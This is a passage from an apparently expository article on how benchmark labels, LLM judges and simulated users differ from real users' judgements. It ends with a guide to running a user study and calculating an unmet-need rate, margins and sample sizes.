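Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 versions of the prompt. For comparison, two groups of trained human assessors in an earlier TREC study had a kappa of 0.52. The researchers then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning, and kappa varied from 0.50 to 0.72. They could not tell from reading the prompts which would do well. A finding that GPT-4 agrees with assessors therefore applies only to the prompt tested, and another team's wording may do much better or worse.

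Thomas and colleagues checked whether their best prompt had won by chance by splitting the documents in half at random 1,000 times. In every split, the prompt that did best on one half beat the plainest prompt on the other half. Since the documents came from only 250 topics, most topics probably had documents in both halves. The check is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of prompt carries over to new documents than to new needs.

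Asking the model to score topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall label raised kappa by an average of 0.21. Adding TREC's narrative, which explains what counts as relevant, raised it by only 0.06. The researchers suggest that the model's background knowledge already covered much of the narrative. That is plausible for a query about the Hubble telescope's achievements, where most people want much the same thing, but a model could not learn from background knowledge that Ruth uses a wheelchair.

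### The label-maker as a ceiling

In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff, a researcher at the institute that runs TREC, objects to model-made labels on more general grounds. Soboroff points out that a search engine and an assessor both have to decide whether a document is relevant, so they face the same problem. If a model were the best judge of relevance, its developers would use it as the search engine. Whoever makes the labels also sets the highest score that any system can reach, because a perfect score means matching the labels exactly.

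Suppose a model labels a timetable, a poster and the concert hall's travel page relevant to Ruth's question, and the notice about the lift not relevant. A search engine that lists the first three documents and then the notice has an average precision of 1. A better search engine, which knows about the lift and puts the notice first, has the three "relevant" documents at ranks 2, 3 and 4. Its average precision is

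(1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.64

The better engine loses a third of its score because it is right where the labels are wrong. Soboroff concludes that when a new model improves on the one that wrote the labels, its improvements are scored as mistakes.

The same arithmetic applies to human labels, as Soboroff admits. The defence of human labels is that search engines are built to match people's understanding, which makes that understanding a sensible ideal. The ceiling also matters less when systems are far below it. An engine that returns pages about the wrong railway will score badly with either set of labels, and a model can cheaply identify the failure.

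Soboroff accepts labels written by a model if it has more information about relevance than the systems under test, for example because it has learned from human labels on the same topics. Bing's approach arguably meets that condition, at least in part, because the labelling model receives a description of the searcher's need, while the search engine works from the query. Soboroff also sees a role for models in catching assessors' mistakes, though a bare prompt such as "Did you mean relevant?" could lead assessors to defer to the model too readily.

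### When the ranker and the judge are the same model

The ceiling is a practical problem because search engines now use language models to rank their results. In 2024, TREC compared human labels with those of Umbrela, an open-source tool based on Bing's approach. The rankings of 75 systems were similar under both sets of labels, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and the team that analysed the results concluded that Umbrela could replace manual labels. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They had contributed to the wider debate about the exercise through a team entry designed to expose the weakness.

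The entry, from the team WaterlooClarke, pooled the top results of 15 ordinary searches, had GPT-4o grade them much as an LLM judge would, and ranked them by those grades. It came 5th when scored with Umbrela's labels and 28th when scored with human labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They re-ranked every system's results using Umbrela's labels and scored the new lists with the same labels. The table shows how closely the human and automatic rankings of systems agreed, measured by Kendall's tau.

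| Systems compared | As submitted | After re-ranking with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | About 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Twelve of the re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Anyone who read only the automatic scores would have thought search was nearly solved.

Re-ranking improved the systems, as their scores with human labels consistently rose. So a model can stop being a useful measure of rankers because it is a good ranker itself. The table also shows that circularity is only part of the problem. Among the top 20 systems, agreement was already low before any re-ranking, and about a quarter of the pairs changed places. However, human assessors had labelled only 27 queries, and a second group of people might also have reordered systems with such close scores.

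In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested directly whether language-model judges favour language-model rankers. They took the top 100 passages for each query and ordered them either with language models or by human labels. Some of the human-label orderings followed the labels exactly, and others had some passages deliberately swapped between the top and bottom of the list. On one TREC collection, the exact ordering scored 0.892 with human labels, and the best model-based ranker scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the exact ordering scored 0.864 and the same ranker scored 0.947. Gemini also scored every model-based ranker above the orderings with a single swap, whereas human labels scored those orderings above every model-based ranker.

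Balog and colleagues read this as a clear bias towards rankers that use language models. Some of it probably is, but the comparison gives the human side a similar advantage. An ordering built from one group's labels is bound to score well against those labels, just as a model's ranking does against a model's labels. When Parry and colleagues scored a second group of human annotators against the original labels of a similar collection, those annotators reached only about 0.81. A fairer test would use labels from a third group of people who had contributed to neither ranking. The bias did not seem to extend to writing style. Balog's team had a model rewrite 4,000 passages, and the judge rated the new versions no higher than the originals.

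Clarke and Dietz argue that only people can supply the standard, because a model isn't doing a task that requires the information. But a TREC assessor isn't doing one either, and Soboroff describes the assessor's label as a prediction about a report that nobody will write. The argument therefore supports labels from the people who asked the question more strongly than labels from assessors, and Bing's searchers come closer to meeting its condition than TREC's staff do.

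### Judges that see how the search went

Assessors often misjudge usefulness because they see only a query and a page. A model can read a record of the whole search, and since 2025 researchers have tested whether that helps. In *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave a model the searcher's task, the pages they opened, the order they opened them in and the time they spent on each. The model first picked the very useful pages, then the fairly useful ones from those that remained, then the somewhat useful ones, and labeled the rest not useful. Because the order of the pages in the prompt can affect the choice, the researchers repeated each step five times with the pages shuffled and took a majority vote.

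To write the instructions, they asked 31 students to think aloud while rating pages, and took the six descriptive words the students used most, including "detailed", "specific" and "comprehensive". Adding these words to the prompt improved the model's labels on the students' own searches and on an older set of searches by other people.

Dewan, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation*, went further by having one model study 304 rated pages and draft rules for each level of usefulness. They merged the drafts by hand and gave the rules to other models, along with a record of everything a searcher had done during a task. Both teams tested their methods on searches from the laboratory study by Mao and colleagues, in which the searchers themselves had rated how useful pages were.

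| Source of the labels | Rank correlation with searchers' own ratings |
|---|---|
| Outside assessors judging relevance | 0.34 |
| Outside assessors judging usefulness | 0.35 |
| Wang and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 0.38 |
| Dewan and colleagues, with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method surpasses outside assessors, but its lead is too small to be sure of. With 651 pages in the test, each correlation could be off by about 0.07 in either direction. The outside assessors' usefulness ratings were also slightly closer to the searchers' on average, differing by 0.92 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.98 for the model. It is fairer to say that the model did about as well as a person who had never met the searcher, so it is still useful given its low cost.

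The 0.53 is a much bigger improvement, but the model's input included the searchers' own satisfaction ratings for each query and for the whole task, as well as outside assessors' relevance labels. When Dewan and colleagues left out the satisfaction ratings on a different set of searches, the correlation for the same model and method fell from 0.41 to 0.35. Someone who can ask searchers how satisfied they were could usually also ask them which pages helped.

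Even when they don't use those ratings, both methods need a person to have done the search already. They can extend a few hundred people's ratings to a large log of past searches, but they can't predict how useful a new system will be before anyone has tried it. They can also reproduce the searcher's mistakes. If Ruth spent two minutes copying down train times and then closed the browser, a judge would have good reason to label the timetable very useful, even if she was wrong to rely on it.

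### Judges that know about the asker

Another way to improve a judge's guess is to tell it something about the person asking. In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, adding invented follow-up questions and answers sometimes changed which model won, and it made judges rely less on surface qualities of the reply. This makes sense because a judge who doesn't know what the asker needs has little to go on except style and general quality. The added context also helped expose hidden biases in the models' default answers. A reply that seems neutral may actually suit one kind of asker, and a judge can see this only by considering several different askers.

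What the judge learns matters, though. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) told six models to judge documents while playing different personas. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, the personas included a single parent campaigning for education reform and a designer of nightclub interiors. Others were experts in the field, a checker of evidence and a professional search rater.

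With the four strongest models, the choice of persona made little difference to the overall ranking of search systems. Kendall's tau with the human ranking stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. Individual systems still moved, by up to 17 places when GPT-4o was the judge. The smallest Llama model was much less consistent, with a tau as low as 0.63.

Giving a model a suitable persona did not reliably bring its labels closer to human ones. A persona improved GPT-4o's agreement with human assessors on at most 37% of queries. Qwen2.5-72B improved on the most queries (74% on one collection) when its persona was unrelated to the subject. If the personas had worked by supplying the asker's point of view, the unrelated ones should have done worst.

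Mohtadi and colleagues present the personas as a way to find out which systems' scores depend on the judge's outlook. The results support that use, but not the use of a persona in place of facts about the need. Telling a model to judge as a wheelchair user might lead it to raise the question of step-free access, but wouldn't give it the times when staff lock the lift at Eastmere. Follow-up answers like those in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues can state such a fact.

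Even a well-informed judge may fail to predict one person's verdict, as the MyScholarQA judges did despite seeing the same context as the users.

### Models that play the user

A judge can only assess a conversation that already exists. To find out how an assistant handles an incomplete question, somebody has to ask it one and respond to what it says. Simulated users can do this more cheaply than people, and they already play the customers in benchmarks for service agents. Four studies have compared simulated users with real ones, and their findings appear to conflict.

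Bean and colleagues also ran their medical experiment with simulated patients. They gave a language model the same scenarios as the human participants and told it to describe the symptoms in lay terms, without drawing on medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for the human participants. The models alone had named one 94.9% of the time, so the drop with simulated patients was a little over half the drop with human participants.

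Subtracting 26 points would correct for the rest only if the simulated patients failed on the same cases as people, but their scores barely predicted the human results. One likely reason is that a model playing a patient has the whole scenario in its prompt, writes clear, complete messages, and is unlikely to overlook the right diagnosis in a list of three. The people in the experiment lost correct answers both when writing their messages and when picking out the diagnosis.

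To address this problem, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a simulated user on some of the human conversations in ChatBench, then used it to predict how accurate people would be with the model on questions the simulator had not seen. Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy by more than 0.20. So a simulator can learn some of the ways people go wrong if it has examples. But the new questions came from the same benchmark and the people were the same kind of online worker, so the result doesn't show whether the simulator could also predict, for example, how a frightened patient would describe a headache.

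*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks handled by AI agents. Changing the model that played the customer changed the same agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between agents that developers want to measure. The simulated customers also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

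Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of moderate tasks and 40% of hard ones with real customers, but on 80% and 30% in simulation. With equal numbers of each task type, both averages are 55%, so the simulation appears accurate. It would still mislead a developer who used it to decide which tasks needed work.

The errors also varied with the customer's dialect. Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. The simulated customers were worse substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English than for other customers. An average over all customers would therefore understate the errors for the people whom the agents served worst.

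The most favourable result comes from SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues' collection of 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. They tested how closely simulated users' messages resembled people's and how well the resulting ratings of assistants matched people's ratings. The best simulators worked from a user profile that included background and writing style. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.7 on both tasks.

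That is a good result for predicting approval, but a simulator that copied human ratings perfectly would also copy the 10 out of 10 that one student gave a tutor for a wrong total.

The four studies conflict much less once their targets are set side by side.

| Study | What the simulated users had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | People's wording and their ratings of assistants | Correlation of about 0.7 for ratings, with user profiles |
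| Chang and colleagues | People's accuracy on each question | Correlation rose by more than 0.20 after training on human conversations |
| Bean and colleagues | People's success in naming a relevant condition | About 60% instead of under 34.5%, and little power to predict human results |
| *Lost in Simulation* | Agents' success with customers, by difficulty and group | Too low on hard tasks, too high on moderate ones, and worse for some groups |

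Simulated users did best at reproducing ratings, and worst at reproducing task success when they hadn't learned from people's attempts at the task. One plausible reason is that many things that affect a rating, such as a rude or rambling reply, appear in the conversation. Task success can depend on a detail the person never typed or a sentence they skimmed, and neither leaves much trace. The tasks also differed, so what the simulated users had to reproduce can't fully explain the gap.

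None of these four results settles whether simulated users would rank closely matched assistants in the same order as real users. The high correlation between the LLM supervisor's ranking of service agents and the agents' task success does not settle it either, because simulated customers produced both the conversations and the outcomes.

### Where a substitute is good enough

The hypothetical judge that flagged 60% of disliked items and 30% of liked ones was still good enough to choose which answers people should see first. It would be a poor measure of how often answers fail, though. If 10% of the answers that a benchmark marks correct leave the asker's need unmet, and the judge flags good and bad answers at those same rates, the share it flags is

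0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.33

A developer who treated every flag as a real failure would report an unmet-need rate of 33% instead of 10%. But 18% of the flagged answers are real failures (0.06 / 0.33), nearly twice the rate among all answers. A developer who had time to show only 100 answers to real askers would find about 18 failures by starting with flagged answers, compared with about 10 by choosing at random. They would still need a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

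The evidence also supports using models to label large numbers of documents, provided that labels from real searchers guided the choice of model and prompt and people keep checking the results. Bing has trained assessors relabel a sample every week. When large disagreements appear, its staff side with the model about as often as with the assessors. Model-made labels can also separate weak systems from strong ones, but they are a bad basis for choosing between the leading systems, especially if one of them ranks its results with the same model.

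Simulated users are most trustworthy for studying the assistant's behaviour rather than people's. A researcher could have a model play Ruth, instructed to mention the wheelchair only if the assistant asks about her circumstances, and count how many assistants ask. The count doesn't depend on whether the simulated Ruth behaves like a real traveller, as long as the model follows that instruction. But it would not show how many real travellers would answer the question or act on the reply. The researcher also has to know about wheelchairs and lifts before writing the instructions, so the test can only cover needs that somebody has already thought of.

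## How to add a user study to a benchmark and measure the gap

To find needs that no test designer has thought of, a benchmark team has to ask the people who have them. None of the studies described so far collected all the data needed to calculate an unmet-need rate. The medical and mathematics experiments assigned the problems, and the MyScholarQA study had no benchmark labels for the reports its users read. The calculation requires two verdicts on the same answer, one from an assessor and one from the person who asked the question. The table shows one way to get them.

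| When | Who | What they do | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Asker | Says what they have to do or decide, and by when | Get home to Holm after a concert on Sunday |
| During it | Asker | Talks to the assistant until they have finished | Asks about the last train and reads "23:10" |
| Straight afterwards | Asker | Says whether the need was met | Yes |
| In the next few days | Assessors who see only the conversation | Label the answer as the benchmark would | Correct |
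| Once the outcome is known | Asker | Says again whether the need was met | No |
| At the same time | Researcher | Checks the outcome independently, where possible | A taxi receipt from Sunday night |

### Letting people ask in their own words

A team can recruit people as a need arises, through a notice inside the assistant or a panel whose members report back when they next have a question. The askers should resemble the people the benchmark is meant to represent, so a benchmark of travel questions needs some travellers who can't use stairs. The team should pay everyone the same, whatever they say about the answer. It should also turn away emergencies and have an expert check any risky advice before the asker acts on it.

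It would be much cheaper for the team to write the questions itself, but a single wording leaves out the other ways users might express the same need. Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015) measured this variation in *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*. They turned 180 TREC topics into short "backstories" and asked online workers what they would type into a search engine first. After cleaning, the data contained 7,969 queries from 98 workers, 5,046 of them distinct. In one backstory, the reader's city has adopted a zero-waste policy and the reader wants to know which recycling projects have worked. The 44 replies included 25 different queries. Eleven people typed "successful recycling projects", and one typed "council website".

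The researchers ran the queries through search software and compared how much the wording, the topic and the search system affected the scores. They used partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after allowing for the other two. It was 0.53 to 0.59 for wording and 0.19 to 0.28 for the system. These figures overstate the effect of wording, because a factor with nearly 5,000 levels will explain a good deal of the variation by chance. For average precision, the usual correction lowers the figure from 0.55 to about 0.43 for wording and from 0.20 to about 0.16 for the system, so wording still has a much larger effect. Unusual queries also tended to find documents that no TREC assessor had read, and these counted as irrelevant.

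An assistant probably handles odd wording better than a 2015 search engine did. But the workers were all given the same need, and real askers also differ in which facts they mention. The team should therefore give the assistant each question exactly as the asker typed it, including spelling mistakes. It should also spend its budget on covering more needs rather than studying a few in depth.

### Recording the need without changing it

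If researchers don't record the need before the conversation, askers may unconsciously adjust their account of what they wanted to fit what they got. But recording the need can change it, as Mizzaro warned. Open questions such as "What do you have to do or decide?" and "When do you have to do it?" are safer than tick-boxes. Ruth's answers won't mention the lift, but they only have to identify her goal, so that a researcher can ask on Monday whether she reached it.

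The record of the need can also influence how the asker words the question. Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016) explain in *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* that they gave participants their tasks as audio recordings because many people in an earlier study had read the written task description aloud to the voice assistant. An asker who has just typed a statement of the need may likewise paste it into the chat, which would give the assistant a better question than it usually gets. To avoid this, the team can take the record by voice, or at least clear it from the screen.

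It can also measure the effect by skipping the record for a random fifth of askers and comparing their opening messages with everyone else's. Chang and colleagues split the ChatBench workers into two groups for a similar reason. They suspected that trying a question alone first would change how people used the assistant.

### Judging the whole task

The team has to decide what counts as one answer. Kiseleva and colleagues describe someone planning a weekend by voice who checks the weather, finds a hotel and gets directions to it. Then the assistant mishears "go back to first hotel" and loses the context, so the person has to start the search again. Most of the replies were fine, but the person is no closer to booking a hotel.

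Kiseleva and colleagues had 60 people carry out such tasks and rate both the parts and the whole. Satisfaction with the whole task had a correlation of 0.50 with the average rating of its parts, 0.69 with the lowest rating and 0.71 with the highest. A single step can spoil or save a task, so a team can't work out overall satisfaction by averaging the ratings of the parts. Completion was very important to satisfaction with making a phone call, while effort was key for planning a night out. Asking about effort separately is useful because a user may take 40 minutes of rephrasing to get what they need.

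The unit should therefore be one need, and the asker should give one verdict on the whole conversation. Assessors should label the same conversation by the benchmark's usual method, whether that is an answer key, a rubric or an LLM judge. Live questions have no answer key, so if the benchmark uses one, an expert has to write the reference answer from the typed question alone. If the benchmark normally scores only the first reply, the assessors can also label that reply separately. Ruth might get "23:10" from the first reply and hear about the lift in the second, and comparing the two labels would show how much the follow-up helped.

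A second group of assessors can read each asker's record and what the asker said later, then label the same answers. Suppose they reject 70 of 110 answers that the first group passed but the askers found useless. The first group passed those 70 because it lacked this information. The other 40 need a closer look, since either the assessors still don't understand the need or the asker is wrong about the subject, as Martin was about his ulcer.

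### Asking at once and asking again

*Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments* (Jiang, He and Allan, 2017) tested what to ask searchers and when to ask it. Twenty-eight students searched the web for ten minutes on each of four assigned tasks. After reading a page, they rated how much useful information they had got from it. When time was up, they reopened every page and rated its usefulness and, by TREC's criteria, its topical relevance. They also rated how well they had achieved the task's goal.

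A statistical model with only background facts, such as the student's familiarity with the topic, explained 11% of the variation in goal achievement. Adding relevance ratings raised this to 18%. Adding usefulness ratings instead raised it to 35% when students gave them during the search and 36% when they gave them later. So whether researchers ask about relevance or usefulness matters much more than when they ask, at least within ten minutes. However, the students judged their own success, and someone who felt a page was useful may also have felt successful.

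Jiang and colleagues also conclude that assessors and searchers disagree mostly because different people are judging, rather than because one group rates relevance and the other usefulness. In their study, when the same student rated a page for both, the correlation was 0.83. In the laboratory study by Mao and colleagues, where outside assessors judged relevance and searchers judged usefulness, it was about 0.33. The students gave both ratings in one sitting, so a wish to be consistent probably explains some of the higher correlation. Still, a team can't get the asker's view by asking its assessors to rate usefulness instead of relevance.

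*Understanding Ephemeral State of Relevance* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2017), a second paper on the same students, examined how their ratings changed between the first rating and the second. Students changed their rating of a page's trustworthiness in 43% of cases and of how easy it was to follow in 38%. The average change was only about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Early usefulness ratings depended mostly on whether the page told the student something new, and later ones mostly on whether it was on topic. The researchers suspect that people in the middle of a search don't yet know enough to judge what to trust. They recommend asking afterwards, which is simpler and predicts people's experience about as well.

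For an assistant, this means asking once at the end of the conversation instead of interrupting after every reply. The study doesn't show that one question is enough, because the students had learned more about the topic after ten minutes but nobody had acted on anything. People often approve of answers that later fail, so the team needs to ask again once the outcome is known. For Ruth that is Monday, but someone choosing a degree course may need a year. The team can read the asker's record back to them and ask, "Did the assistant give you what you needed for this?" A yes or no answer avoids having to choose an arbitrary cut-off on a scale.

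Some people won't answer the later question, and they may be the ones who had the worst experience. Suppose 100 of 500 participants don't answer it. If 425 of the assistant's 500 answers were labeled correct, and 110 of the 340 correct answers with a later verdict left the need unmet, the true share of correct answers that did so could be from 26% (110 of 425) to 46% (195 of 425), depending on the 85 missing verdicts. Paying a good part of the fee on completion of the second form is a cheap way to narrow that range.

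### Calculating the gap

Let L be 1 if the assessors label an answer correct and 0 if they don't. Let S be 1 if the asker says, once the outcome is known, that the need was met, and 0 otherwise. An invented study of 400 needs produces these counts:

| | Need met (S = 1) | Need unmet (S = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled correct (L = 1) | 230 | 110 | 340 |
| Labelled incorrect (L = 0) | 18 | 42 | 60 |
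| Total | 248 | 152 | 400 |

Three figures describe the gap. The vertical bar means "given that".

net gap = mean L − mean S = 340/400 − 248/400 = 0.23

unmet-need rate = P(S = 0 | L = 1) = 110/340 = 0.324

reverse rate = P(S = 1 | L = 0) = 18/60 = 0.30

The benchmark score would be 85%, but the assistant met only 62% of needs, a net gap of 23 points. The net gap is the easiest of the three measures to explain, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in it. The assessors and askers disagreed about 128 of the 400 answers, or 32%. Of these, 110 were labeled correct but useless, and 18 were useful despite being labeled incorrect, so the 18 offset part of the 110. The unmet-need rate is the measure most relevant to a user, because it is the chance that an answer the benchmark counts as correct will not meet the user's need, here about one in three.

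With independent needs, the 95% margin for the unmet-need rate is

1.96 × √(0.324 × 0.676 / 340) = 0.05

or 5 points either way. The reverse rate comes from only 60 answers, so its margin is about 12 points.

These margins cover luck in who took part, but not mistakes in the verdicts. Random mistakes don't cancel out here. If 5% of askers tick the wrong box, an assistant that met every need would still appear to have an unmet-need rate of 5%. With a share e of random slips, the corrected rate is

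(measured rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

For e = 0.05, this lowers the measured 32.4% to 30.4%. The correction is small here but would matter for an assistant with a true rate of 3%.

The team should also calculate the rate from the verdicts that askers gave straight after the conversation. If 20 of the 110 had said yes at that point, the immediate unmet-need rate would be 90/340, or 26%, and the extra six points in the later rate would be failures that a feedback button could not have caught. The independent checks of the outcome should go in a separate column, so that the table still shows cases where the asker is satisfied but the advice fails. Martin, who is pleased with advice that doesn't work, would count as "met" in the table above and "failed" in the new column.

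### Extending the result to a larger benchmark

A benchmark may have thousands of questions, far too many for a user study. The earlier formula for the share of needs an assistant meets, N = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)w, offers a shortcut. Here m is the unmet-need rate, w is the reverse rate, and c is the share of correct labels. If the assistant gets 80% of the larger benchmark right, the estimate is

0.8 × 0.676 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.601

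so it would meet about 60% of needs. The uncertainty in the two rates gives a margin of between 4 and 5 points, however many questions the benchmark has. Subtracting the net gap of 23 points from 80% would give 57% instead. That shortcut is wrong if the two rates stay fixed, because the net gap itself then changes with the share of correct labels.

The estimate assumes that both rates carry over from the study to the benchmark, which can easily fail. Suppose the study's 340 correct answers consist of 200 to factual questions, 40 of which left the need unmet, and 140 to requests for advice, 70 of which did. The unmet-need rates are then 20% and 50%. If 90% of the correct answers in the larger benchmark are to factual questions, its unmet-need rate would be 23%, and the estimate of needs met would rise from 60% to about 68%. A team with enough answers of each type can calculate the rates separately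 and weight them to match the benchmark, but it can't adjust for differences it hasn't recorded. If nobody ever had the needs behind the benchmark's questions, the 60% only estimates how often needs would be met if people with real needs asked similar questions.

Statisticians have worked on the same problem with LLM judges in place of benchmark labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual setup, which has a large set of answers with only a model's judgements and a small "calibration set" that also has human labels. The small set alone gives an imprecise estimate and the large set alone gives a biased one, so the methods combine them. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) corrects the result on the large set by the judge's average error on the small one, much as Chen and colleagues did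 with predicted star ratings. This works when the small set is a random sample of the same questions. The user study in the invented example probably isn't, since 85% of its labels were correct, compared with 80% in the benchmark.

The extra labels add more precision when they predict the asker's verdict better. In the invented study, the correlation between L and S is 0.28. Even if the 400 needs were a random sample of the benchmark, an unlimited supply of labels would reduce the variance of the estimate by only 0.28², or about 8%, the same reduction as adding 33 askers to the 400.

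More elaborate sampling doesn't help much either. For this estimate, the best split of 400 follow-ups, about 320 correct answers and 80 incorrect ones, would narrow the margin by less than a tenth of a point. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) likewise recommends using automatic scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the full cost. If the team particularly wants to know the reverse rate, it can follow up more answers labelled incorrect. Following up 200 of them instead of 60 would reduce the margin on that rate from 12 points to about 6.

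### Several answers from one person

It is cheaper to get two needs from each of 200 people than one from each of 400. But a demanding person will be demanding both times, so the second verdict is partly a repeat of the first. If each person gives k verdicts, and two verdicts from the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n verdicts are worth

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With two each and a correlation of 0.2, 400 verdicts are worth 400/1.2, or about 333, and the margin on the unmet-need rate grows from 5.0 points to at most 5.4. That is a fair price for halving the recruitment. With ten verdicts each from 40 people, the 400 are worth only 143. Those 40 people could answer questions all year without ever being worth more than 200 independent askers (40/0.2).

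When benchmark questions come in groups, scores within a group can rise and fall together, which the ordinary standard error ignores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a standard error that includes the covariance of scores within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. For a user study, that means reporting the number of people as well as the number of needs.

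### The ceiling on correlation

Researchers often report a correlation between labels and users' ratings, and a low one may only mean that the ratings are noisy. Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. In the standard model, the correlation that a researcher observes is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of labels × reliability of ratings)

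Suppose the labels have a reliability of 0.8 and the askers' ratings have a reliability of 0.75, which was the correlation between the early and late usefulness ratings in the study of students. The observed correlation between labels and ratings can then be at most √(0.8 × 0.75), or about 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.5 therefore implies a true correlation of about 0.65.

The team can measure how reliable the labels are by having two assessors label the same answers independently. The askers' reliability is harder to measure, because a person who changes their verdict between Saturday and Monday may have judged carelessly or may have followed the answer and missed a train. The team can ask what has happened since the conversation. People who haven't yet used the answer have little reason to change their minds, so the differences between their first and second verdicts give a rough estimate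 of the noise in the askers' judgments.

You can also find the ceiling by simulation. Chang and colleagues simulated as many answers to each question as they had real ones, using the model's accuracy as the probability that each answer was correct. They repeated this 100 times and got a ceiling of 0.88 to 0.94.

Yes-or-no verdicts also limit the correlation when the labels and the verdicts are positive at different rates. In the table of 400 needs, 85% of the labels are positive but only 62% of the askers' verdicts are, so the correlation between L and S could not exceed 0.54 even if the verdicts were perfectly reliable. For such data, the unmet-need rate is easier to interpret than a correlation.

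### Testing whether two assistants change places

A developer choosing between assistants wants to know whether the one with the better labels also meets more needs. Suppose assistant A, the one in the table, has 85% correct labels and meets 62% of needs. Assistant B has 89% correct labels but meets only 56% of needs, also in a study of 400. The order appears to reverse, but to be confident of that, the developer has to show that B's lead on labels and A's lead on needs are both too large to be due to chance.

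The lead on labels is the easy part of the gap to measure. Both assistants can answer the same 5,000 benchmark questions, and Miller recommends comparing their scores question by question. Assistants tend to do badly on the same questions, so this comparison removes much of the noise without requiring more questions. A four-point lead would be well outside the margin of error.

The lead on needs is harder to establish, because each need can go to only one assistant. The team has to assign needs to assistants at random, and the margin on the difference is

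1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 400) = 0.068

The six-point lead could therefore be random variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the team would have to include about 1,050 needs for each assistant.

If 400 people each take one need to A and another to B, in random order, each person's two verdicts can be compared directly, and demanding people lower both scores rather than just one. The correlation between a person's verdicts, which made some verdicts redundant in a single study, now makes the comparison more precise. With the same correlation of 0.2, the margin falls to 6.1 points, which is still slightly too wide.

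Five assistants make ten pairs, and a team that tests every pair at the usual 5% level has a fair chance of at least one false positive. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that corrects for this across all pairs and calculates how many items a comparison needs. The team can also draw a new sample of people from the study at random, with repeats, and rank the assistants again. After a thousand draws, it can report how often one assistant ranked above another. Each draw has to keep all of a person's verdicts together, for the same reason that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases.

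### Cost, privacy and repeatability

Expert rating and outcome checks cost more than paying the askers. ChatBench paid participants $5 for about 25 minutes, or $12 an hour. At that rate, 200 people who each spend an hour on two conversations and the follow-up would cost $2,400. If two experts spend five minutes each on every answer, and someone spends ten minutes checking each outcome, the 400 answers take about 133 hours of skilled work, or $8,000 at $60 an hour. Testing whether two assistants swap ranks, with 1,050 needs for each, would cost more than $50,000. These figures leave out design, recruitment and software. A team that can't afford to check every outcome can check a random quarter and still estimate how often askers are mistaken.

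Privacy is a bigger problem with live needs than with assigned ones, because people reveal far more when they bring their own questions. Before releasing ChatBench, whose questions were assigned, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o search each participant's conversations for personal data. It flagged three of 823 people, but two of them had only rewritten a mathematics question about someone's birthday in the first person. Ruth's conversation includes her destination, the night she will be out and, if the assistant asks, her disability. Anyone who knows the town might still recognize her if her name were removed, and removing the mention of her wheelchair would hide why the answer failed. It is safer to publish only the counts and to get separate consent before assessors read the conversations.

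Researchers also can't repeat the study exactly, because people's needs don't last. Testing a new model requires new participants, and the rates measured for the old model may not apply, particularly if the new one asks more questions or guesses more. A small repeat with 100 needs would give some warning of a change in the unmet-need rate, but it would miss a change smaller than about 11 percentage points.

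If the askers agree, the team can turn the askers' needs into backstories like those Bailey and colleagues wrote. Ruth's would mention the wheelchair and the concert, and the correct answer in its key would be 20:52. Developers could then test future assistants on the same need as often as they like, with paid participants or simulated users as a first screen. The rewriting needs care. One of the 2015 backstories, about oestrogen treatment in Britain, omitted the TREC topic's word "postmenopausal", so the workers may have been searching for something slightly different from what the assessors had judged. Backstories, like simulated users, also cover only needs that somebody has already discovered.

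### When labels are enough

Many tests don't need a user study. Labels are enough when the typed question contains the whole need, as a well-written exam question does. They are also enough for checking whether an update has broken something, or for discarding a model that gets half the timetable questions wrong. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts automatic ratings in place of human ones when the stakes are low and what is being measured is well defined, but not for matters such as safety or mental health.

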